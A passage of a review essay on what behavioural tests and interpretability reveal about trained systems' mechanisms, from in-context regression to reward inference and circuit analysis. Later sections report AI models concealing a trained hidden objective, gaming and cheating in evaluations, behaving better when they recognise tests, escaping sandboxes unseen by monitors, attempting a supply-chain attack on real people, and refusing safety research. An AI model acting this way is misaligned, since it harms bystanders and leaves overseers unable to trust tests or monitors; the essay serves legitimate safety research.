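Noise in the outputs also changed the best match, which became ridge regression with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a well-trained network should behave this way. If the weights and noise follow bell curves, ridge regression gives the average of the possible weights, each counted according to its probability given the data.

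Akyürek and colleagues also varied the number of examples. With fewer than eight, many sets of weights fit perfectly. For instance, if the only example has an input of (1, 2) and an output of 5, the weights could be (1, 2), (3, 1) or (5, 0). The transformers' predictions matched those of the smallest weights that fit, which in this example would be (1, 2). This is evidence against methods such as averaging the most similar examples, but it does not show how the network finds the weights, because gradient descent from zero also ends at (1, 2). Each of its steps is a multiple of the input.

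To look for intermediate results, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to recover quantities from a transformer's activity. The probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. That order makes sense, but recovering Xᵀy does little to distinguish the procedures in the table, because they all use it. Recovering a quantity with a probe also doesn't show that the network uses it. A more direct test would be to replace the activity that encodes the weights with activity from another prompt, and check whether the predictions change to match the other prompt's weights.

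### Evidence for faster methods

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues argued that transformers improve their predictions too quickly from layer to layer to be using gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer network on linear regression problems with 20 hidden weights. To measure the error at each layer, they froze the network and trained a new readout to predict the output from that layer's activity.

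From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match that progress grew exponentially, with some individual layers equivalent to hundreds of steps.

Gradient descent also converges slowly when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, as in prompt B. Fu and colleagues tested this with variances of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as with evenly varying inputs. The transformer had 12 layers, so it could not have taken 2,000 gradient descent steps at one per layer.

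The researchers do not claim that transformers use Newton's method in particular, because another method that uses curvature also matched the layers' rate of progress. They proved that a transformer can implement Newton's method, but their construction performs one iteration per layer and needs eight additional layers, so a 12-layer network could complete only four iterations. The trained network matched 21 iterations, so it must have worked differently from the construction, which is another reason for caution.

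The readouts are another reason for caution, because each one learned to extract the best prediction available at its layer, and the next layer may not use the same information.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fu and colleagues point to later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method, and *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for the resemblance. GD++ transforms the inputs using S to even out the directions, and plain gradient descent lacks this kind of information. Whether to call the result gradient descent or a Newton-like method is partly a question of terminology, but the experiments do rule out one plain gradient step per layer in the deeper networks.

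### Reading the procedure from the weights

More recent studies have tried to extract the whole procedure a network has learned instead of comparing the network with known procedures. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. Some networks had no restrictions, some could use only a compressed version of the data, and some had to divide the data among several simulated machines.

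The researchers then simplified the trained weights by grouping similar values and removing small ones, and checked that this did not hurt performance. In the unrestricted networks, this left three numbers per layer. The same short update rule appeared under all three restrictions, and was GD++ for regression with a single output.

Lutz and colleagues also compared their rule with the networks' activity after every layer. Averaged over ten training runs, the mean squared difference never exceeded about 0.0005, while the entries of the original matrices had a mean square of roughly 0.1. This match at every layer is much stronger evidence for the rule than a match in the final predictions, since eight gradient steps and three Newton iterations would produce different intermediate results even if they led to the same predictions.

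Other architectures and training methods have led to other procedures. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) studied regression with one input variable and an intercept. The least-squares slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of the inputs and outputs and V is the variance of the inputs. Attention multiplies and adds but can't easily divide, so Hagiwara's solution uses layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the list's standard deviation.

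Suppose the list is V, a, −a and −V, where a is very small and proportional to C. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is about V/√2, so normalisation turns a into about √2a/V. The network can therefore do the division it needs without a series of gradient steps. Hagiwara reports that a trained network mainly used this method. But the training included a penalty on the weights and used the least-squares prediction itself as the target, and both choices may have favoured a direct calculation.

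A change of training target can also replace a procedure that the network has already learned. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) describes transformers that write out successive estimates of the weights. They first learned to imitate gradient descent and then trained on the true weights. After the second stage, their estimates approximately followed the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one:

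w_new = w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw) + β(w − w_previous)

*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists further examples, including ridge regression in a transformer trained on tasks that share a common structure. Which algorithm a transformer uses for linear regression therefore depends on the architecture, the data and the training target.

Even networks with the same design may learn different rules. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are prompts altered to cause large errors. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random initial weights, and between transformers and classical algorithms. If all these systems carried out exactly the same procedure, an attack on one would work on the others. However, the networks could all approximate least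 squares and still have different small, exploitable flaws.

### Do the results apply to language models?

The regression experiments do not establish that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent or Newton's method. Fu and colleagues describe a 2023 disagreement over this. One group found that language models given examples behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while another argued that real language models do not learn in context this way. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* called the mechanism a major open problem.

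Language models probably differ from the networks in these experiments, which were trained only on regression problems and so had to infer new weights each time. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text and might recognise a familiar task from the examples, or copy a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

Even small changes in format matter. In most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, each input shared a position in the prompt with its output. When they gave inputs and outputs separate positions, as in text, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. The first layer seemed mainly to combine each input with its output.

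*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tests a small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on regression problems and compares its errors with those of one gradient step and GD++. The comparison is useful, but a similar average error would not be enough to identify the procedure the model uses.

A network trained only to make predictions can acquire a learning procedure that nobody specified. Von Oswald and colleagues connect their result to mesa-optimisation, the emergence of an optimiser inside a trained network.

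### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent using rewards, specify what the agent should predict. For example, DQN, a standard algorithm for video games, trains the agent to predict future reward. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the agent's prediction for the next situation multiplied by a discount. If the reward is 1, the next prediction is 5 and the discount is 0.99, the target is 5.95. The agent's output means "expected future reward" because the rule trains it to predict that quantity.

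Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left this meaning open. Their agents output the probabilities of their actions along with extra predictions that have no predefined meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, acts as the learning rule. The process has four steps:

1. Many agents act in different environments, all using the same meta-network.
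2. The meta-network reads each agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for its action probabilities and its predictions.
3. Each agent adjusts its own weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer search estimates how a small change in the meta-network would have improved the agents' performance, and makes that change.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. By the end of training, it is a learning rule that can train new agents from scratch. Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a larger set of 103 environments. The rules outperformed or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments that were not used to discover them.

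The role of the extra predictions is easier to see in a simpler rule from 2020, Learned Policy Gradient. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) gives its update to the agent's weights, θ, as

Δθ ∝ π̂∇log π(a|s) − α∇D(y‖ŷ)

The learned rule supplies π̂ and ŷ. The first term makes the chosen action, a, more likely in situation s if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves the agent's prediction, y, towards the target ŷ, where D measures the difference between them. The rule uses the agent's predictions for the current and next situations to calculate both targets. The predictions therefore affect how the agent learns to act, and the outer search can give them whatever meaning makes that learning more effective.

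The meaning of a prediction depends on its reader, as with the foragers' inverted signals. Two separate searches could therefore produce rules whose predictions look unrelated but serve the same function.

### What the predictions carry

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) tried to recover expected future reward from the predictions of Learned Policy Gradient. This worked almost as well as a standard method designed to predict that reward. The predictions also settled on stable values, although nothing in the design guaranteed they would.

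Oh and colleagues found that the predictions in the 2025 rules identified important events some time before they happened, including large rewards and changes in the entropy of the agent's policy. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities across actions. A prediction of entropy could give the rule early information about situations in which the agent has not settled on an action. Ordinary predictions of future reward do not contain this information.

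These findings show what the predictions contain, but not how the meta-network turns them into targets or why that helps agents learn. Researchers could investigate this by removing the information about entropy from the predictions before they reach the meta-network, then checking which targets change and whether agents learn more slowly.

The predictions may also do something quite different in a new setting. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. They report that the extra predictions came close to maximum entropy, meaning they were spread almost evenly over all the options and carried little information about what would happen. They conclude that the predictions still helped, by preventing the agents from settling too early on a narrow set of actions. The entropy they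 report, 8.485, is hard to interpret because they describe predictions with 600 options, and the entropy of a single such prediction cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 600, about 6.4. The figure may combine several predictions.

It is also unclear whether another search would find a similar rule. Giannakakis and colleagues could evolve 20 populations of foragers and compare the results, but discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated the procedure on a much smaller scale, using 16 randomly generated games. Even this took about 616 hours of graphics-processor time, and Gaspard had the resources for only one run.

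Gaspard's comparisons show that very different rules can reach similar scores. On Seaquest, an Atari game, agents trained with Disco103 averaged 441 points and agents trained with DQN averaged 389. There were only five agents per rule and their scores varied widely, so the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors. The agents were also small and read the console's memory instead of the screen, so their scores are weak evidence of what either rule can achieve at full scale.

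Some rules differed more clearly during training than in their final results. On four of the generated games, Gaspard measured scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is DQN's final result. After 500,000 steps, agents trained with the newly discovered rule had reached 0.74, while DQN had reached 0.99. After 4 million steps, the new rule's agents had reached 0.98.

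## What behaviour alone can show about a trained system

People who test a trained system often want to conclude something about its mechanism, for example that a forager uses the delta rule or that a language model has no hidden objective. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In the tests, the system behaved as a system with mechanism M would.
2. It would also behave that way in every other situation that matters.
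3. No other mechanism it could have would behave that way.
4. So the system has mechanism M.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and testers can check the first premise directly. But a finite number of tests always leaves some situations untried, and more than one mechanism may fit even a complete record of behaviour. Edward Moore proved both points for simple machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956).

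### Moore's machines

Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. The present state and the input determine the next state, and the present state alone determines the output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and see the outputs but cannot open the machine.

Suppose two machines each have one button and a light. Machine A has two states, and each press switches it between them. Machine B has six states in a row, and each press moves it to the next state until it reaches the last, where it stays.

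| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Machine B | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | on |

An experimenter who stops after five presses cannot tell which machine is on the table. The sixth press shows which it is, but a machine with 1,000 states could behave like machine A for much longer. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would differ in a further experiment. No finite experiment can therefore identify a completely unknown machine.

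Experiments can show more when the number of states is limited. If two machines with n states each can be distinguished at all, a sequence of 2n − 1 steps is enough. Moore also showed that a finite experiment can identify an unknown machine with a known number of states, inputs and outputs, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and that all its states can be told apart from outside.

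The first condition is needed because an experiment can permanently change a machine. Once machine B has reached its last state, an observer can learn nothing about the other five from further presses. The second is needed because behaviour can only identify the smallest machine that produces it. A machine that counts presses in a cycle of four, with the light on after the first and third, will always match machine A, so someone who saw every output would still not know whether it had two states or four.

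Even when a finite experiment exists, it may be too long to perform. For example, a lock with two buttons and 40 states may open only after the right sequence of 39 presses. Someone who does not know the combination may have to try all 2³⁹ sequences, or about 550 billion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens. If a developer had trained the model to respond strangely to one of them, testers who chose prompts at random would almost certainly miss it.

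### Anderson on representation and process

Psychologists met the problem of equivalent mechanisms in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether the mind stores mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, abstract statements about objects and their relations. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between the two. A representation yields no predictions until someone specifies the processes that operate on it, and changing the assumed processes can make up for changing the assumed representation.

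His proof starts with a model that encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, transforms it by a process T and converts the result into a response by a process D. Let f be a mapping that turns each of the model's representations into one of another kind, and suppose that f can be undone. A second model can then store the new representations and use the processes

T* = f T f⁻¹

D* = D f⁻¹

where the operations run from right to left. For example, one device stores a number and doubles it at every step, while another stores the number's base-2 logarithm and adds 1. When the first goes from 8 to 16, the second goes from 3 to 4. Both report 16 once the second has converted its logarithm back. The motor network of an inverted forager compensates for a reversed signal in the same way.

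Response times may not distinguish two models that give the same answers. Anderson argued that his second model can reproduce the timing too, because it goes through a matching series of steps. His example was an experiment in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image, and take longer when it is tilted further. An imagery theorist can explain this by a mental picture that turns in small steps until it is upright. In Anderson's propositional version, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and each step changes only the number that gives the letter's orientation. Both models take more steps for a larger tilt, so both predict longer response times.

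However, the match in timing depends on Anderson's assumption that the second model's operations could run faster. If that model has to convert its representation into a picture, rotate it and convert it back, it must do all three in the time the first model takes to rotate. Without the assumption, if a rotation takes 20 milliseconds and each conversion at least 15, the second model would need at least 50 milliseconds per step, and response times would be evidence against it. Anderson conceded that better knowledge of the brain might rule out such assumptions, but nobody had that knowledge at the time. He also pointed out that a simpler process is often available, as in the letter example, where nothing has to be converted.

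Anderson accepted that efficiency and plausibility could narrow the choice of format. Some experiments suggested that complexity slows people when they match verbal material but not when they match pictures. A theory with a single format could reproduce this result only by assuming that the mind has a fast matching method but doesn't use it for verbal material, which Anderson thought outrageously inefficient. He expected such evidence to show at most that the mind uses two formats, not what they are.

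Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This objection is serious because real theories often disagree about what information the mind keeps. If the mind stored a letter as a list of its lines without their lengths, no process could recover the lengths, and this theory would predict confusions between letters that a theory of stored pictures would not.

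Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credibility as an image model just because it accounts for the same data. Anderson had already partly answered this in his paper. He agreed that a successful prediction supports the theory it came from, but held that it supports the representation and process together, not the representation alone.

Anderson's argument is therefore strongest when theorists may assume any process they like. Each independent fact about the process, such as how fast it can run or what it can recover, rules out some of the rival accounts.

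### Reward functions with the same best behaviour

The same difficulty arises when researchers infer goals. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the best behaviour is the one with the highest total. Later rewards usually count for less, because the calculation multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour.

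Doubling every reward changes no choices. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour, since all behaviour is then equally good. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious case called potential-based shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

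In the discounted sum of rewards along a path, the potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential is left. Every path from the same start therefore loses the same amount, and the best path stays the best.

For example, an agent at its nest can eat nearby food worth 5, or walk to a distant patch and eat food worth 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at the nest, −10 at the patch and 0 after the meal.

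| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the nearby food | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Walk to the patch | 0 | 0 − 9 − 2 = −11 |
| Eat at the patch | 10 | 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 |
| Total for the nearby food | 5 | 3 |
| Total for the patch | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −11 + 0.9 × 20 = 7 |

The agent walks to the patch under either reward function. An observer would conclude that it dislikes the walk if they inferred the shaped function, but that it is indifferent to the walk if they inferred the original.

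Changing the conditions can distinguish the two sets of rewards. Suppose that one time in three the trial ends after the walk, with no meal or further reward, so the meal at the patch counts for two thirds as much. Under the original rewards the patch is worth 6, and the agent still walks there. Under the shaped rewards the patch is worth 1, so the agent eats the nearby food, which is worth 3.

*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that observing an agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward function up to an added constant. The result applies to agents that choose somewhat at random but favour better actions, and it assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices.

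### Agents that may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. A planner may be biased, forgetful or worse. An agent that walks to the patch could have any of these combinations:

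- a planner that maximises reward, and rewards that favour the patch
- a planner that minimises reward, and the same rewards with their signs reversed
- a planner that ignores reward and always walks to the patch, with any rewards at all.

More observations would not resolve the ambiguity, because different pairs of planner and reward function can fit everything the agent would do in every possible situation. The ambiguity is also wider than in the studies of flies and mice, which inferred learning rules from choices but assumed a model of how the animals chose.

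Choosing the simplest combination can lead to the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that combinations like those in the list are about as simple as any that fit. A description of a planner that ignores reward only has to describe the behaviour. A true account of a person takes more information, because it must also separate what the person wants from the mistakes the person makes.

All the combinations of preferences and planner produce the same behaviour, so the ambiguity is arguably harmless for prediction. But it matters to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, or to know what it would do if its planner improved. With a better planner, the agent would stop walking to the patch if it had been going there by mistake rather than because it prefers the patch.

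Another reply is that some of the combinations may not really differ. Anderson was willing to call the distinction between two models almost meaningless if every operation in one has an exact counterpart in the other. A double reversal of sign looks like such a case. The reply does not cover the planner that ignores reward, because nothing in that planner corresponds to comparing one option with another.

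Armstrong and Mindermann argued that observers have to add assumptions that they cannot get from the behaviour itself. People routinely do this with each other, for example when they take regret as a sign that a choice was a mistake. With an artificial agent, observers can also support such assumptions with evidence other than behaviour, such as the record of its training and findings about its circuits and activations. How well this evidence supports them is a separate question.

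### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers who look for a hidden objective in a language model usually have no way to check their answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model whose objective they knew. They trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. One flaw, which they had invented, was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

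Four teams had three days to find a model's objective, which they had not been told. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that success depended heavily on samples of the training data.

This is weak evidence about the limits of studying behaviour alone. Only one team lacked inside access, and it had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. In a later test, Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, and the text revealed information about the flaws. An outsider could in principle have found the same thing by prompting. But an outsider who noticed the chocolate would still have had to connect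 it with dozens of other oddities before suspecting that a single objective explained them all.

Auditors of ordinary models do not know whether there is anything to find. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. These refusals are hard to interpret because a model that declines the work has no opportunity to sabotage it.

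In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. Its targets were real people with no part in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's investigation of the failure, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications.

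The model might have attacked because it misunderstood who was real. To test this, the researchers asked it directly about similar situations. It often attacked in cases where it had said that an attack would harm real people. Such a misunderstanding cannot explain those attacks, although several other mechanisms can.

### Models that recognise tests

Machine B would have stopped alternating after the fifth press no matter who pressed the button, but a language model may behave differently because someone is testing it. Testers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness makes tests that use only a model's outputs less valuable, especially tests for deception.

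Passing tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises none, it would pass ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a model does not misbehave this often. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its chance of passing each test is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%, and it would pass all ten about 60% of the time.

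Recent models differ in how they respond to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the slightly older Fable 5.1.

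The work, which the post describes as very tentative, covers one change to one task. The extra line might also have acted as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, apart from any effect of being watched. Still, Fable 5.2 had taken almost no shortcuts in most of the staged temptations that peralice tried, but took them in an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A tester who had only the staged results would have thought it far more honest than it was.

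The same difficulty applies to developers' own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's other results for this effect.

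In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some were weakening faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures:

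- Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- In the most weakly protected of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models had managed less than 15%.

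A model can consider whether a situation is a test without deciding that it is or acting differently, so the 96% does not measure how many results are misleading. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. With those included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

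The problem-solving result matters because testers often treat a model's written reasoning, which is also output, as a view of its mechanism. A model that can do more without writing it down leaves less of a record. 凤凰网 mentions that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching.

Two organisations can therefore agree on what models did but disagree on why. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in connection with the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because training improved or because the models recognised the evaluation. Repeating the same tests would not settle this, so it would be more useful to vary how much the situation resembles a test while keeping the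 temptation the same. If the models still behaved well as the signs of a test disappeared, recognition would be a less likely explanation.

### What behavioural tests establish

Tests give direct evidence of performance under the conditions they cover. If testers draw 300 cases at random from some range and the system fails none of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of cases in that range, without knowing anything about its mechanism. But a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass this test about three times in four, and would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The 1% bound is also no longer guaranteed if the system is given cases from outside the range or can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

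A model may seem to have a skill because it completed a difficult task, when it actually exploited a weakness in the task or its surroundings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A pass gained this way shows that the model can produce a passing answer under those conditions, but the model may still fail a user who needs the skill itself.

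A single test result can rule out a mechanism. For example, if one step of gradient descent and ridge regression give different answers to a regression prompt, a network's consistent answer to that prompt rules out at least one of them. Testers therefore learn most by first working out where the candidate mechanisms disagree, then testing there.

Anderson made the same point in defence of psychology. A model that has exact equivalents can still be wrong, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes all of its equivalents. Undesired behaviour can likewise refute a claim about a trained system, even when the system may have recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An attack in a simulation refutes the claim that the model never attacks targets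 it thinks are simulated, and a model can be wrong about whether its targets are simulated, as Mythos 5 was in July.

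## Whether looking inside a network settles how it works

Someone who has all of a network's weights can calculate its response to any input and the effect of any change to its parts, but a list of weights doesn't explain how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe what the weights do as an algorithm people can understand, and more than one algorithm may fit the same weights.

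*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field's basic terms. A feature is an interpretable property that the network's neurons encode, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a small set of neurons and connections that performs a particular task.

### Circuits and interchange interventions

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search for an explanation. In the circuit-first approach, researchers look for a circuit that, when run alone, gives the same answers as the whole network, and then work out what its neurons do. In the algorithm-first approach, they propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that act like its variables.

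The main test in the algorithm-first approach is the interchange intervention, which moves a value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = h₁ − 2h₂

An output above 0.5 counts as true. A researcher thinks that the network computes "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)", with h₁ as the OR and h₂ as the AND. To test h₁, the researcher takes these steps:

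1. Run the network on a source input, such as (1, 0), and record h₁, which is 1.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (0, 0), but replace h₁ with the recorded 1. The output is now 1, or true.
3. Do the same in the algorithm. The OR from the source is true and the AND from the base is false, so the algorithm also gives true.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of source and base pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. In this example the outputs match for all 16 pairs, whether the researcher swaps h₁ or h₂. If the researcher had mistaken h₁ for the AND and h₂ for the OR, the outputs would have differed for the pair above. The AND is false for both inputs, so swapping it should not change the output, but swapping h₁ does.

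### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, and they found 85 that gave the right answer for every input.

They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, with some range of activity standing for true and the rest for false. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect alignments with the network's neurons, including at least one for each algorithm.

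They repeated the searches on many other small networks.

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network learns up to 4 logic gates at once | Number falls | Number falls |
| Training inputs include noise | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |

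In the experiment on size, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Training on more than four gates made no further significant difference.

The rise with size is compatible with the finding of Huang, Singh and colleagues that larger recurrent networks resemble one another more. They compared the mechanisms of different networks, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted the possible descriptions of a single network.

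Part of the rise comes from the number of connections, which grows from 10 in a network with hidden layers of two neurons to 40 in one with layers of five. If a circuit is perfect, adding a connection that never affects its answer produces another perfect circuit. Ten such connections can therefore turn one circuit into 1,024, all of which count because the researchers did not require circuits to be as small as possible. They considered choosing the sparsest circuit, but found that simplicity could not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a quite different explanation.

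These networks are tiny, so a language model might not have the same problem. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the training images. Each forms a circuit in the full network when combined with all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

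They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would. One possible reason is that, in their own experiments, networks that learned several tasks had fewer explanations. A language model has far more to learn than four logic gates, but it also has far more neurons, and the experiments do not show which difference would matter more.

### How far the explanations conflict

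Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons. Two explanations can therefore be incompatible even if they hardly disagree. Readers can check this in the appendix, which lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network.

In half of these interpretations, one neuron in the first layer computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and another computes NOR (true only if both are false). Both send their output to a neuron in the next layer, which is an OR gate in some interpretations and copies the NAND neuron's output in others.

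| Inputs to the network | NAND neuron | NOR neuron | OR of the two | Copy of the NAND neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never occurs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two descriptions differ only for a combination that no input produces. If such differences do not count, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

The remaining six differ in where they draw the line between true and false. The published cut-off points imply that each hidden neuron in the circuit has three activity levels, for zero, one and two true inputs. A logic gate has only two values, so an interpretation has to group the middle level with one of the others. A description that kept all three levels would cover all 24 interpretations.

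The algorithm-first results for the same network include similar duplicates. Four formulas had 12 perfect alignments in total, but they form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in that true and false are swapped. For example, "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" is equivalent to "NOT ((a AND b) OR (a NOR b))" and aligns with the same neurons. Counting each pair once leaves six alignments.

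The counts therefore exaggerate the disagreement, though it is hard to tell by how much. The circuit with 24 interpretations was one of the sparsest. The network's 59 circuits averaged about 1,900 interpretations each, some of which may differ more seriously.

Two explanations that involve different neurons can also both be correct. If each of two circuits gives the right answers on its own, the network may use both at once. A complete explanation would then include both circuits.

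Researchers could also settle some differences by experiment. If they set the NAND neuron to 0 and the NOR neuron to 1, the next neuron's response would show whether it acts like an OR gate or like a copy. It is less clear whether the answer matters, because the network never enters that state by itself.

### Probes that find too much

Another source of ambiguity is the tool researchers use to read a network's activity, such as the probes that Akyürek and colleagues trained on transformers. Suppose a layer only copies two inputs, a and b. A probe that can only take weighted sums will fail to recover a XOR b from this layer, but a more flexible probe will succeed every time because it computes the XOR itself.

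A flexible motor network helps a forager to use an inverted signal, but a flexible probe can mislead the researcher.

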